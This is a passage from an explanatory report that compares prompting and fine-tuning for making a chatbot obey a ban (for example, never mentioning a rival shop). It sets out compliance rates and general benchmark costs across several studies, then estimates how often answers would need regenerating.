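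| Pan and Wang, Qwen3-14B | Rules in the prompt | 91% | 73.3% | 74.7% | – |
| | O³ | – | 61.9% | 74.7% | – |
| Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 mini | Prompt | 84% | – | 71% | – |
| | Training to obey the prompt | 94% | 66% | 71% | 94% (93% before) |

The general scores measure different things, so they are comparable only within a study. In the first two studies, the prompt enforced the ban poorly, so the small drop in general scores is little evidence of how much an effective prompt would lower them. Pan and Wang come closest to an equal comparison, because their prompt rules and O³ fine-tuning both brought the hazardous biology score close to guessing. The prompt lowered the MMLU score by 1.4 points, and the fine-tuning lowered it by 12.8. Yamashita and colleagues' results suggest that a better training method might narrow that gap.

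For a fair comparison, the shop's owner should first decide how often the chatbot must obey the ban, for example in 95% of conversations that invite it to mention Prime Sport. If a method falls short, the owner should strengthen it before comparing mathematics scores, by rewording the prompt, training for longer, or checking each finished answer and generating a new one if it breaks the ban. With this last option, Castricato and colleagues' trained 13B model, which mentioned the rival in 15% of its replies, would need at least 1.2 attempts per reply on average, and the untrained model, at 34%, at least 1.5. Regenerating answers would hardly affect arithmetic scores, because a solution to a GSM8K problem almost never mentions the rival.
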